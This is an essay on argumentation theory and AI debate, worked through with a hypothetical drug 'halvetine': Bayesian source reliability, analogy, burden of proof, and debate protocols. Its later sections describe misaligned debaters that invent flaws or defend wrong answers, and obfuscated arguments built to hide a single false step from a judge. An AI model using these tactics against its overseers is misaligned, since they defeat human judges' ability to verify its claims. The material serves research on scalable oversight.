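Suppose an impartial Dr Lind would call a safe drug safe 90% of the time and a harmful drug safe 10% of the time. Her opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the judge's probability that the drug is safe from 0.5 to 0.9. Con argues that the company's money makes her more likely to call a harmful drug safe. If the judge accepts that she would do so 60% of the time, the ratio falls to $0.9/0.6=1.5$, and her opinion raises the probability only from 0.5 to 0.6.

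If Con proved that Lind would praise the drug whatever the facts were, the ratio would be 1 and the judge's probability would return to 0.5, but go no lower. Lind's approval would count *against* halvetine only if she were more likely to call a drug safe when it was harmful than when it was safe.

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show how to handle a judge who isn't sure whether a source is reliable. The judge works out how probable the report would be from a reliable source and from an unreliable one, and averages the two according to how likely each is. Suppose there is a 3 in 8 chance that Lind is impartial, as described above, and a 5 in 8 chance that she is simply a mouthpiece, who calls any drug safe 90% of the time. The probability that she would call a harmful drug safe is then

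$$\tfrac{3}{8}\times0.1+\tfrac{5}{8}\times0.9=0.6$$

which is the 60% figure again. This deals with the mixed case that the critical questions left open, where Lind led a careful review but draws half her income from the company.

Better evidence can't fully make up for a doubtful source. Even if the impartial Lind never made a mistake, her report would raise this judge's belief only from 0.5 to 0.625, because the judge may be listening to the mouthpiece. Hahn and colleagues plot the same effect for a source with a 0.6 chance of being reliable. Even when they increase the likelihood ratio of the evidence it reports to nearly ten trillion, the listener's belief levels off well short of certainty.

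### A debater's own word

When experimenters assign Pro to argue that halvetine is safe, Pro will say so whether or not it is true. Both probabilities in the likelihood ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1, and Pro's bare assertion should not change the judge's estimate of whether halvetine is safe. The same is true for Con, and for any claim that either debater would make whether or not it was true and that the judge can't check. A debater's confidence and fluency also give the judge no evidence if it would sound the same arguing the other side. In the original proposal, where the agents choose their own answers, the choice might carry some information, but only if they choose true answers more often than false ones.

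Evidence loses some of its value when a debater has selected it, too. Suppose ten liver specialists have assessed halvetine, each as accurate as the impartial Lind, and their errors are independent. If the drug is harmful, the chance that at least one of them calls it safe is $1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$. If it is safe, at least one almost certainly will. So if the judge learns only that Pro has found a specialist who approves, the ratio is about 1.5, even though that specialist is honest and competent. A specialist the judge picked at random would have given a ratio of 9. Con can make up much of this loss by reporting what the other nine said.

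### Where would the numbers come from?

Walton and the philosopher Robert Ennis objected that people seldom have exact probabilities for the premises of everyday arguments. Hahn and Oaksford reply that the numbers represent uncertainty and can be as rough as the problem allows. A judge could use just five values, from 0.1 for "very unlikely" to 0.9 for "almost certain", or could use ranges. A *sensitivity analysis*, which repeats the calculation with different inputs, then shows how much the roughness matters. If the halvetine trials detect harm between 80% and 95% of the time, the probability of safety lies between 0.83 and 0.95, so the judge does not need the exact figure.

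Hahn and Hornikx add that ratios may be easier to judge than absolute probabilities. They also note that people have applied the method to hard real cases, as Joseph Kadane and David Schum did when they used it to reconstruct the whole body of evidence from the Sacco and Vanzetti murder trial. Hahn and Hornikx also cite experiments in which the theory predicted people's ratings of arguments well.

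The reply works when any reasonable guess leads to the same verdict. It helps the lay judge in the halvetine debate less, because he or she can't tell whether a trial would catch harm 90% of the time or 20%, and can only ask the debaters. A catch rate quoted by Pro is another assertion by an assigned debater, and it carries no weight until the judge can check it or Con concedes it. The formula is still useful here because it shows that the judge needs to know how often these trials would have caught harm.

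The prior raises a similar difficulty. A judge who knows nothing about halvetine might give "safe" and "harmful" a probability of 0.5 each, but one who divides the possibilities into "safe", "mildly harmful" and "severely harmful" might give each a third. Hahn and Oaksford discuss the same puzzle with an urn of white, red and blue balls, and answer that nobody can be equally ignorant about everything at once and that the starting point matters less as evidence comes in. The starting point does matter less when one can keep drawing from the urn, but a debate may offer only a few pieces of weak evidence. After the poor trials, a judge who started at 0.5 is at 0.54 and one who started at a third is at 0.37, so they would name different winners.

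Walton's deeper objection was that a claim and its denial can both be plausible. Suppose a small man accuses a large man of assault. It is implausible that the small man would have picked the fight, but it is also implausible that the large man would hit him in front of witnesses. The probabilities of "he did it" and "he didn't" can't both be high. Hahn and Oaksford answer that this is ordinary conflicting evidence. The difference in size raises the probability of assault, the presence of witnesses lowers it, and the judge has to combine the two into one probability. They seem right, and their answer also resolves the case that troubled Lumer, in which two sources who are each right 95% of the time contradict each other. One source's report has a likelihood ratio of 19 and the other's has a ratio of 1/19. Their product is 1, so the listener returns to the prior.

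### What arguers owe each other

Some faults in an argument seem to have little to do with probability. If Con asks what Lind's opinion rests on and Pro refuses to answer, Pro has broken a rule of critical discussion even if halvetine is safe. Pragma-dialecticians such as van Eemeren and Garssen divide a discussion into four stages: the parties discover that they disagree, settle their starting points, argue, and decide what they have resolved. Bayes' rule applies mostly to the third stage, in which the parties argue.

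A Bayesian can treat Pro's refusal to answer as some evidence that it has no good answer. Hahn and her co-authors study how weak praise can lower a listener's opinion, as when someone says only that James is punctual and polite. A speaker who had anything better to say about James would presumably have said it. Similarly, Pro would probably have cited five years of blood tests if it had them. This explains why a judge should grow suspicious, but it doesn't explain why Pro was obliged to answer Con.

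*Rational argument, rational inference* accepts that an argument can go wrong because the evidence is weak or because one party won't let the other speak, and that a theory of one fault doesn't replace a theory of the other. Hahn and Oaksford add that fair rules help people find the truth, since silencing an opponent may suppress the strongest argument. In AI debate, the two standards can still conflict when a debater with the right answer dodges a fair question. The judge should probably still choose the right answer, but doing so rewards the dodge.

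A related objection concerns arguments from ignorance, which are strongest when the claim would have come to light if it were true, as a library loan would in the catalogue. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that some are cogent whether or not this condition holds. A court's acquittal seems to be an example, because the defendant goes free for lack of proof even though guilty people often leave none. One reply is that the court is deciding what to do, not how probable guilt is, so the example concerns the burden of proof.

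### Combining schemes with probabilities

Hahn and Hornikx propose combining argumentation schemes with Bayes' rule. A judge would use the schemes to choose which facts about an expert to check, because Bayes' rule doesn't specify them, and then use probability to work out how much each answer changes the probability of the claim. For expert opinion, they describe a network of linked probabilities that covers all six of Walton's critical questions. It merges expertise and field into one factor and has separate factors for the expert's trustworthiness, the underlying evidence and the reports of other experts. They contrast this approach with Carneades, a computer model of argument that Walton helped develop, which in the end only classifies a claim as acceptable or not.

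Their treatment of arguments from signs covers whether something else would explain the sign better, which Helen could have asked about the bear tracks. In their example, the chance that it has rained is 0.1. Seeing a wet lawn raises it to 0.49, and then noticing that the sprinkler is on lowers it to 0.11. They also find a flaw in the scheme itself, which requires only that the conclusion is generally true when the sign is present. The argument "the sun will rise tomorrow, because cheese contains milk" therefore passes, even though its likelihood ratio is 1.

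Probability can also show that a list of critical questions is incomplete. Walton and colleagues list three for the appeal to popular opinion, and none covers whether people made up their minds independently, which can matter more than how many people agree. If five specialists each have a ratio of 1.5 and judge halvetine independently, their agreement should raise an undecided judge's probability from 0.5 to 0.88. If four of them repeat the fifth, it should rise only to 0.6. Walton and colleagues also count extensive deliberation within a group in favour of its opinion. Hahn and Hornikx object that discussion makes people's errors more alike, and that groups who deliberate often do worse than the pooled judgements of people working alone.

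The combination seems to be the best available answer to the critics who asked what justifies the schemes, because it replaces intuitions about strength with a standard backed by a proof. It is far from complete, since Hahn and Hornikx work through three schemes in detail and expect the approach to extend to the rest. Theorists also still disagree about what to assess in some of the others. Stancu (2026), in *Where Do Slippery Slopes Live*, finds little agreement on this for slippery slope arguments, and proposes combining a "soft" Bayesian approach with pragma-dialectics instead of with Walton's schemes.

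## Arguments from analogy

Con's other argument in the halvetine debate was that the drug closely resembles an older migraine drug that damaged patients' livers. This is an argument from analogy. Walton (2014), in *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*, gives the most widely accepted version of the scheme:

- Case C1 is generally similar to case C2.
- A is true in C1.
- So, presumably, A is true in C2.

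C1 is the *source case* and C2 the *target case*. Here the source is the older drug, the target is halvetine, and A is the claim that the drug damages the liver. Three critical questions go with the scheme:

1. Do C1 and C2 differ in ways that weaken the comparison?
2. Is A the right conclusion in C1?
3. Does some other case, C3, also resemble C2 but call for a different conclusion?

A judge could therefore ask Con whether halvetine lacks whatever made the older drug toxic, whether that drug or heavy drinking caused its patients' liver damage, and whether halvetine also resembles a drug that has never harmed anyone.

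Logic textbooks often use a second version, which replaces general similarity with a list of shared features. In one textbook example, Lucy expects a new Chevrolet to use little petrol because her friend Tom's does. Her argument is stronger if the two cars have the same weight and the same kind of tyres, but tinted windows on both make no difference. Walton points out that irrelevant features add no support, so the strength of an analogy can't be measured by counting similarities.

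There is no general rule for telling which features are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reports that nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for valid analogical inference, or even a plausible candidate. This may be why Lumer found nearly all the analogy schemes so hard to repair. In *Ordinary Language Users' Assessments of Misuse of Argument Schemes*, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2005) found that people rated false analogies less reasonable than sound comparisons. They wrote the false analogies themselves and had three argumentation scholars confirm that they really were false.

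### Predictions and demands for consistency

Govier (1989), in *Analogies and Missing Premises*, distinguishes two kinds of argument within the scheme. An *inductive* analogy supports a factual prediction. Her example is the argument that citizens can abolish war because citizens' movements abolished slavery. It depends on whether those movements really ended slavery and whether war resists reform in similar ways.

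An *a priori* analogy rests on the principle that like cases should be treated alike, and its source case can be invented. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked her readers to imagine that music lovers had kidnapped them and connected their kidneys to a dying violinist, who needed nine months to recover. If the reader may disconnect him, she argued, a pregnant woman may end her pregnancy. The objection that this has never happened is irrelevant. A better objection, which Walton mentions, is that the reader was kidnapped, so the argument covers only women who had no choice about becoming pregnant.

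Courts rely on consistency analogies. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a snail in a bottle of ginger beer that she had no chance to inspect. Courts extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. They didn't extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine it and knew about its defects. The relevant question was whether the victim could have checked for defects, even though a crane looks more like a lift than a ginger beer bottle does.

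Con's argument about the older drug is a prediction. Pro might make a consistency argument about the word "safe". Suppose doctors call another pill safe although it seriously harms one patient in 50,000. Pro could argue that they should call halvetine safe too if it does no more harm than that. Con can't defeat this argument by showing that the two pills have different chemistry. It needs a reason to hold halvetine to a stricter standard, such as that the other pill prevents strokes and halvetine only prevents headaches. That reason wouldn't help rebut a prediction about liver damage.

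The two kinds can overlap. Guarini objects that some of Govier's *a priori* examples have a strong empirical side. Pro's argument about the word "safe" has one too, since it depends on how many patients halvetine harms.

### When shared chemistry matters

Con said only that halvetine "closely resembles" the older drug. Suppose the older drug damaged livers because the body broke it down into a toxic compound. If halvetine breaks down into the same compound, Con has a strong argument. If the drugs share only a part of the molecule that makes them dissolve quickly and has nothing to do with the damage, their resemblance is no evidence of harm. The argument from the shared toxic compound is the valid counterpart to the argument from the shared part of the molecule.

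The philosopher Mary Hesse made this a general condition on scientific analogies: in the source case, the shared features must be causally related to the feature that the argument transfers. Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose four in five drugs that form the toxic compound damage the liver, and one in twenty of the others do. If the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that halvetine forms the compound, the probability of liver damage is

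$$0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.05=0.20$$

If the judge puts the chance that halvetine forms the compound at 90%, the probability rises to about 0.73. If halvetine doesn't form the compound, the probability is 0.05, however similar the two molecules look.

Hesse's condition is somewhat too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of laboratory experiments, including its colour, crooked path and conduction by metals. He predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning, as it attracted the fluid, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to points. Similarly, if eight of the ten drugs in halvetine's chemical family had damaged livers, Con would have a good argument without knowing the mechanism.

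Pharmacologists reason by analogy from related drugs. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Schaumann, who in 1934 was testing whether synthetic compounds with structures similar to morphine's relieved spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it was an effective painkiller. Structure alone didn't single out meperidine, since all the compounds resembled morphine chemically.

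Schaumann's analogy gave him a reason to run tests, and the tests settled the question. Con's analogy may likewise show only that someone should check patients' livers. If the halvetine trials checked them for five years and found nothing wrong, those results matter far more than the resemblance. If the trials never checked them, the analogy makes Pro's claim that "no trial has found harm" even less reassuring.

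### Distinctions and counter-analogies

Walton describes a three-step exchange from HYPO, an early computer model of legal reasoning. One side cites a past case that shares important factors with the present one. The other side either *distinguishes* the cases by pointing to a relevant difference, or offers a *counter-analogy*, a similar case with the opposite outcome. The first side then replies.

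In the halvetine debate, Pro might distinguish the two drugs by saying that halvetine has an extra fluorine atom, which stops the body from making the toxic compound. Con could reply that the body makes the compound from halvetine by another route. Pro might instead offer a counter-analogy with a third drug that also resembles halvetine and that patients have taken for twenty years without liver trouble. Con could reply that those patients took a tenth of the dose.

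Of Pro's two answers, only the counter-analogy is a rebuttal, because it offers evidence that halvetine is safe. The distinction is an undercutter, so it leaves open whether halvetine causes harm in some other way.

To choose between the older drug and the third one, the judge has to know what made the older drug toxic and whether halvetine and the third drug share that property. If they both form the toxic compound, the third drug's twenty years without liver trouble are good evidence for Pro. If halvetine forms it and the third drug doesn't, the third drug's record is almost worthless on this point, even if its molecule looks more like halvetine's than the older drug's does.

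### Judging a comparison without the expertise

A lay judge could follow every sentence of that exchange and still not know who was right. Knowing whether the fluorine atom matters requires some pharmacology, and the judge is relying on the debaters for that.

Lay people can judge analogies well enough when somebody tells them which differences count. Walton discusses the lawsuit over Karen Silkwood, a technician exposed to plutonium while working for the Kerr-McGee Corporation. Her family's lawyer, Gerry Spence, told the jury about a man whose caged lion escaped and ate people. The man had to pay, although he had a good cage and trained guards. The jury found Kerr-McGee liable for more than ten million dollars. Although a lion is not much like plutonium, both are so dangerous that under strict liability law the owner must pay for the harm they do, however careful he was. Spence had explained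 this rule with the same lion in his opening statement, so the jurors knew that they could ignore the company's precautions. The halvetine judge has no similar rule for deciding whether a difference in fluorine atoms matters.

The debaters also choose which comparisons the judge hears. This weakens an analogy just as it weakens a specialist's opinion when Pro has picked that specialist out of ten. If twenty drugs resemble halvetine about equally closely, Con may well find an alarming one and Pro a reassuring one. The judge would do better to ask what happened with all twenty, though the debaters may then argue about which drugs are comparable, and that is again a question of relevance.

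Another option is to make a debater name the shared feature and explain how it produces the effect. This could turn a vague resemblance into a claim the judge can check, for instance in a published study of how the body breaks halvetine down. But Govier observes that people can often see an important resemblance without being able to say exactly what it is. An opponent who fills in the missing principle may refute something the argument never relied on. For example, John Locke argued that an unjust conqueror gains no right over the people he conquers, just as a robber gains no title to a house by forcing its owner to sign it away at knifepoint. An opponent could read this as resting on the principle that promises made under force never give rights, and find an exception to that principle without refuting Locke's comparison.

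Govier's advice to argue about the cases themselves seems right for consistency analogies. For predictions, it is fair to demand a mechanism or a track record. If Con can name neither, the judge has little reason to think halvetine will share the older drug's fate.

### How language models assess analogies

One result looks encouraging for AI judges. In *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on fallacies, and the models correctly labelled false analogies 82% of the time on average. Of the eleven fallacy types that appeared in both test sets, the models did better only on false cause, at 87%.

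But the test items were very different from Con's argument. The first set came from a Reddit forum of joke questions. In one, a doctor has told a man that he and his wife are going to have a "sun", and the man asks how to harness its energy. For the second set, a program combined facts according to a fixed pattern for each fallacy, and a language model turned the results into sentences. The pattern for false analogy was that two things share one property, so they must share another. One example relies on "kidney" containing the word "kid", and kids growing into adults. The models averaged 72% on the jokes and 91% on the generated items.

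These scores don't show that the models can tell a bad analogy from a good one, because the test included no good analogies. For sound items, Xu and colleagues used ordinary sentences from the web. A model that called every comparison a false analogy would have scored 100% on this type. The models tended to find fallacies where there were none, and one flagged the advice that beginners should start with a flat board. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* found a similar tendency in detectors given sound arguments of other types. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that a correct label doesn't prove a model understands what is wrong with the reasoning.

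Research on legal reasoning is closer to what a debate judge has to do. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that comparing precedents is among the hardest tasks for AI, because the model must find a connecting principle that no judgment explicitly labels. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested part of this skill with artificial trade-secret disputes. Each problem paired a current case with a precedent, and each case consisted of four factors that favoured one side or the other. The models also received a diagram showing which legal concerns each factor supports.

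The first task was to list the differences that could make the precedent a poor analogy. The second was to judge whether the lawyers could emphasise or downplay a given difference. Suppose the company in the precedent made its staff sign secrecy agreements, while the company in the current case kept its documents locked away instead. The second company's lawyer can downplay this difference, because both measures show that a company protected its secrets. The third was to find every *significant* difference, meaning one that a lawyer can emphasise and the other side can't downplay.

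All six models got the first task right every time. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored 65% to 92% on the second task but only 11% to 34% on the third. The sixth model, which doesn't reason in this way, scored 30% on the second and zero on the third. The models were much more reliable at identifying how two cases differed than at working out which differences mattered.

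The scoring exaggerates the drop, because one missing or extra difference made the whole answer wrong. The reasoning version of Qwen3 was right about single differences 79% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get four in a row right about 38% of the time, close to its 34% score on the third task. The scoring doesn't explain GPT-5's result, though. GPT-5 was right about single differences 92% of the time, so on the same assumption it should have scored about 72%, but it scored lower than Qwen3.

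Newer models may well do better. But Zhang and colleagues' test was easier than judging a debate in one respect, because the models had a diagram that showed what each factor was relevant to. A judge in the halvetine debate would have to learn that from Pro and Con.

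## Burden-of-proof moves

A judge who can't tell whether halvetine forms the older drug's toxic compound may still have to name a winner. Con will say that nobody should call the drug safe until Pro rules the compound out, and Pro will say that nobody should call it harmful until Con finds some. Each is trying to place the *burden of proof* on the other. The side with this burden must support its claim, or the judge won't accept it. Whoever wins this argument may win the debate without adding any facts about the liver.

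### Fixed and shifting burdens

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for several obligations. In *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, Walton (2008) adopts a distinction that Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor illustrate with a Dutch manslaughter trial. The prosecution has the *burden of persuasion*, which means it must prove that the accused killed the victim and meant to. The law sets this burden before the trial starts, and it stays with the prosecution until the verdict.

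An accused man who pleads self-defence has an *evidential burden*. He must produce some evidence, such as a witness who says the victim threatened him with a knife, but he only has to raise a real doubt. The prosecution may then find a witness who says the accused had time to run away. He will probably lose unless he answers, perhaps by showing that this witness is a friend of the victim. Prakken and Sartor call this pressure to answer the latest good argument the *tactical burden*, and it passes back and forth throughout the trial.

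Debaters can gain a lot by confusing the tactical burden with the burden of persuasion. If Pro can't answer the charge about Dr Lind's fees, Con may claim to have proved that halvetine is harmful, although the charge is only an undercutter. Pro can make the opposite mistake by answering every objection to Lind and then claiming to have proved the drug safe. Those answers only restore the support her opinion originally gave, which may not be enough to prove safety.

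### Presumptions and standards of proof

A *presumption* lets one side treat a claim as accepted, without proving it, until the other side produces evidence against it. Walton analyses it as a conclusion drawn from a fact and a rule. Under England's Theft Act, if the police find burglary tools on someone, that is evidence that he had them for burglary. The conclusion stands unless he offers evidence of another reason for having them, such as working as a locksmith.

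Walton uses two missing-person cases to distinguish presumptions from ordinary evidence. In the first, a man vanished from his house in a city years ago, and a court declares him dead although he could easily have survived. In the second, a hiker has been missing for a month in freezing mountains where nobody has ever survived a week. The lack of any sign of life is strong evidence that the hiker is dead. It is only weak evidence in the city case, and the court relies on a rule that lets other people settle their affairs. An acquittal for lack of proof likewise relies on a rule rather than on strong evidence of innocence.

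The *standard of proof* sets how strong the support must be. In one of Walton's examples, a murder defendant needs only a scintilla of evidence for self-defence, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that he did not act in self-defence. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, while criminal courts require much stronger support.

The cost of a mistake is one reason to raise the standard. On a flight home from a conference, Walton heard the pilot tell passengers to fasten their seat belts although there was no sign of further turbulence, because it was better to err on the side of safety. A needless announcement is a small nuisance, and a missing one could lead to injuries. The same reasoning gives a standard for halvetine. If wrongly accepting the drug as safe costs $a$ and wrongly rejecting it costs $b$, the judge should accept it only when its probability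 of being safe exceeds

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If accepting a harmful drug is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the standard of proof for safety is a probability of 0.9. The good trials raised an undecided judge's probability to just over 0.90, which barely meets that standard. The poor trials raised it to only 0.54, which is well below the standard.

Walton thinks the pilot's presumption rests on more than this kind of calculation, since turbulence might be so unlikely that weighing harms and benefits would favour silence. This is doubtful, because if the announcement is almost no trouble, even a tiny risk of injury justifies it, and if the risk is too small to justify it, the pilot has no reason to speak.

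### When "prove me wrong" is fair

Historians who have searched tombstones and accounts of military campaigns have found no case of Romans decorating a soldier after his death. They can fairly ask a doubter to produce one, because they have already searched and, if the practice existed, the doubter has a reasonable chance of finding an inscription that proves it.

Walton borrows another fair case from the philosopher Erik Krabbe. Wilma says the good skating weather will hold because that is the forecast, and Bruce answers, "So what?" She replies that forecasts are usually reliable and asks why this one shouldn't be. Bruce now has to give a reason to doubt the forecast, because Wilma has supported her claim with a source that people generally trust and he has offered nothing against it.

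The challenge is unfair when the speaker has offered no evidence and the other person cannot meet it. Soon after Keith Ellison became the first Muslim elected to the US Congress, the television host Glenn Beck asked him to "prove to me that you are not working with our enemies". Beck said he wasn't accusing Ellison of anything, and he gave no evidence. Ellison couldn't have disproved the suggestion, because a traitor would keep his treason secret. Ellison replied that he had no need to prove his patriotism. Walton considers it logically correct to demand evidence for such a charge, but warns that people may remain suspicious anyway.

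Pro's challenge to "name one patient whom halvetine has harmed" is therefore fair if Pro has published five years of blood tests for Con to search. It is an evasion if nobody tested the patients' livers, or if the company has the results and won't release them. Con can evade its duty too, by demanding proof that halvetine will never harm anyone, which no trial could provide. Con could fairly demand that Pro "name a trial that tested livers for at least a year", because Pro could do so if the evidence were good.

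### Do burdens come in degrees?

The Danish rhetoric scholar Christian Kock objects to treating the burden of proof as something one side either has or doesn't have, at least in arguments about what to do. In *Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?*, Kock (2007) compares Walton's account to an electrical switch. An argument for a proposal turns acceptance on, and a critical question without a good answer turns it off. One of Walton's questions about any proposal is whether there are other goals to consider. There always are, if only because almost every policy uses money that could go elsewhere, so this question would turn off acceptance of every proposal.

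Kock's main example is the argument that if a country adopts the euro, travellers will change money less often. The argument is true, relevant and impossible to rebut, but few people would adopt a currency for that reason alone. The benefit also matters more to someone who often goes abroad on business than to someone who rarely leaves the countryside, and neither is mistaken. Kock blames the switch model for a bad habit in politics, where people deny every point their opponents make because they think conceding one means conceding the whole case.

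He is right that arguments have degrees of strength, but it doesn't follow that burdens do. The country either adopts the euro or doesn't, so it needs a rule for what happens if the reasons on each side are about equally strong. A burden of persuasion provides that rule by setting a standard of proof, which the case for change either meets or doesn't. For instance, the country might keep the old currency unless the case for the euro is clearly better.

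The objection works better against the tactical burden. If Pro partly answers the charge of bias, Lind's opinion should regain part of its weight, as it does under Bayes' rule. Kock also limits his claim to proposals, such as "regulators should approve halvetine," where reasonable people may disagree about how much risk is worth taking to prevent migraines. The claim doesn't cover statements of fact, such as "halvetine doesn't damage the liver."

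### What each debate format presumes

After the poor trials, the judge thinks there is a 0.54 chance that halvetine is safe. On this evidence, the winner depends on the rules. Pro wins if the judge has to choose between "safe" and "harmful", but Con wins without saying anything if Pro has to prove safety to a standard of 0.9.

| Format | Who has the burden of persuasion? | What happens if neither side is convincing? |
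|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between two answers | Both sides equally | The judge's prior or a guess decides |
| Proposer and critic, where the proposer must prove the answer | The proposer | The answer fails |
| Proposer and critic, where the answer stands until refuted | The critic | The answer passes |
| The judge may declare the dispute unresolved | Whichever side wants a ruling | Nobody wins |

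*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) puts the burden of proof on the proposer. Its debates concern ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Under the judge's instructions, one verified mismatch is enough to reject the proposer's grid, but a plausible story is not enough to accept it. The judge also rules on whether the critic was right to agree or disagree, so a critic who objects to everything will often be wrong. Concessions don't count as evidence, which removes one of the reasons Kock's politicians have for never conceding.

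A dishonest critic can exploit either version of the proposer-critic format. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes instructions for a "misaligned" critic, who tries to make the judge reach the wrong conclusion about a solution by defending it if it is wrong and inventing a flaw if it is right. Such a critic could get a wrong answer accepted by keeping quiet when answers stand until refuted, or get a right one rejected with one convincing invented flaw when the proposer has to prove the answer.

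Letting the judge withhold a ruling avoids some forced guesses. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), a language model scores each challenge and rebuttal for logic and ethics, and can rule for either side or return "unresolved". But if training rewards a draw more than a loss, a debater with a weak case has a reason to confuse the judge.

The rules don't fully control what a judge presumes. In *consultancy*, the usual comparison for debate, a single AI argues for one assigned answer. Formally, the AI has the burden of persuasion, but *When does debate help a weak judge* warns that hearing only one side can make judges more likely to agree with it.

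### Obfuscated arguments

In all these formats, a critic who says that an argument is wrong should be able to say where the error is. An honest critic can't do this with the long arguments that Barnes and Christiano call *obfuscated arguments*. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which of the many steps are wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Known tests can quickly show that such a number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. "There is an error somewhere" is the honest answer, although it looks like an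 evasion. They don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, since the honest debater could explain that checking their own proof is easy and finding factors is hard.

They also explain how to build such arguments. To defend a false claim F, a dishonest debater picks a statement A that is as likely as not to be true, then argues for "A" and for "if A, then F". In formal logic, exactly one of these is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true, so nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. The debater then splits each part in the same way, giving four parts with only one false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 parts, and still only one is false.

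Checking a few steps tells the judge very little. Suppose Pro defends halvetine with a 20-step argument, and the judge thinks it equally likely that every step is right or that exactly one is wrong. The judge picks one step at random, examines it properly and finds nothing wrong. This was certain to happen if the argument is sound, and had a 19 in 20 chance of happening if it is flawed. The probability that the argument is sound becomes

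$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times0.95}\approx0.51$$

Checking three different steps would raise it only to 0.54, and the judge would have to check 18 of the 20 to pass 0.9. If Pro instead had 20 separate pieces of evidence, and its conclusion failed only if at least ten of them were wrong, three checks that found no errors would be enough to reach 0.90.

No simple rule about who bears the burden of proof solves the problem. If the critic has to point to the flaw, false arguments win when their flaws are hidden well enough. But if saying "there is an error somewhere" is enough, a dishonest critic can defeat any long argument, even a sound one. The honest debater could resolve this by showing that its opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. However, it may know this only from experience with many similar problems, which is hard to convey to a lay judge.

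Barnes and Christiano encountered this with human debaters arguing about physics problems, such as how icebergs float. They could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments were long too. Two of them already had about 30 steps each when less than half expanded. In those two, the debaters' largest disagreement over a single step was about 100% versus 96% confidence, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side.

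They concluded that debate can verify an argument only if the argument is short enough to be searched for a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite several. They also concluded that many important decisions have no argument of either kind to support them. The PSPACE proof doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw.

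### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the critic to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, gives an answer, and the estimator, Bob, gives the probability that the answer is "yes". Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
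2. She divides the claim into smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for these, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

In the last round, the human judge rules on the current claim directly.

Alice earns points by predicting Bob's errors. If he gave a claim a probability of 0.8 but his probabilities for its parts imply only 0.5, she gains 0.3 if she said "too high" and loses 0.3 if she said "too low". In the last round, the judge's ruling replaces Bob's new probabilities. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, including her small starting reward, which is larger the more probable he thinks her answer is.

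This makes the claim "there is an error somewhere" precise. If Alice offers a 20-step argument with one unknown flaw, Bob can give each step a 0.95 chance of being true and still give the conclusion a chance of zero, because he also says that exactly one step is false. If Alice picks a step at random and says 0.95 is too low, she gains 0.05 when the step is true, which happens 19 times in 20, and loses 0.95 when it is false. On average she gains nothing, and Bob wins if neither side can find the flaw.

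Bob could also use this tactic against a true argument. If all 20 steps are true and Alice knows it, he is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.05 on each step. To keep Bob from gaining by this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues make each later round count for more, by a factor $\rho$ that depends on how fragile the argument is. An argument is *$\rho$-stable* if the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong when each part has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. For the 20-step chain, $\rho$ is 20, because any one error makes the conclusion wrong and the errors may never coincide.

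Their example of a more stable argument is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. The number of debates needed before training has a useful signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds. With three rounds, this means on the order of 64 debates for the studies and 8,000 for the chain. Picking one of 20 steps at random in each round would also take about 8,000 debates, so the method saves nothing over random picking for a long chain.

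The main theorem guarantees an honest Alice a minimum average reward, whatever Bob does, if her argument is stable and she knows the answer to every smaller claim in it. If she often lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below that minimum, up to a small error, and takes little more computing than hers. This holds even for unstable arguments, so when the protocol fails, it tends to reject true answers rather than accept false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Alice to a programmer who has to supply enough tests to show that her code works, while the reviewer may doubt it without finding a bug.

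The theorem depends on several conditions that may not hold in practice:

- Bob must be able to draw on whatever Alice knows. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving says that the guarantee fails if she is a much stronger or very different model.
- The judge must rule correctly in the last round. Irving accepts that a systematic human bias could break the method.
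- Bob has to consider every combination of true and false parts, and 20 parts have more than a million. Alice therefore has to divide her argument into a few parts at a time.
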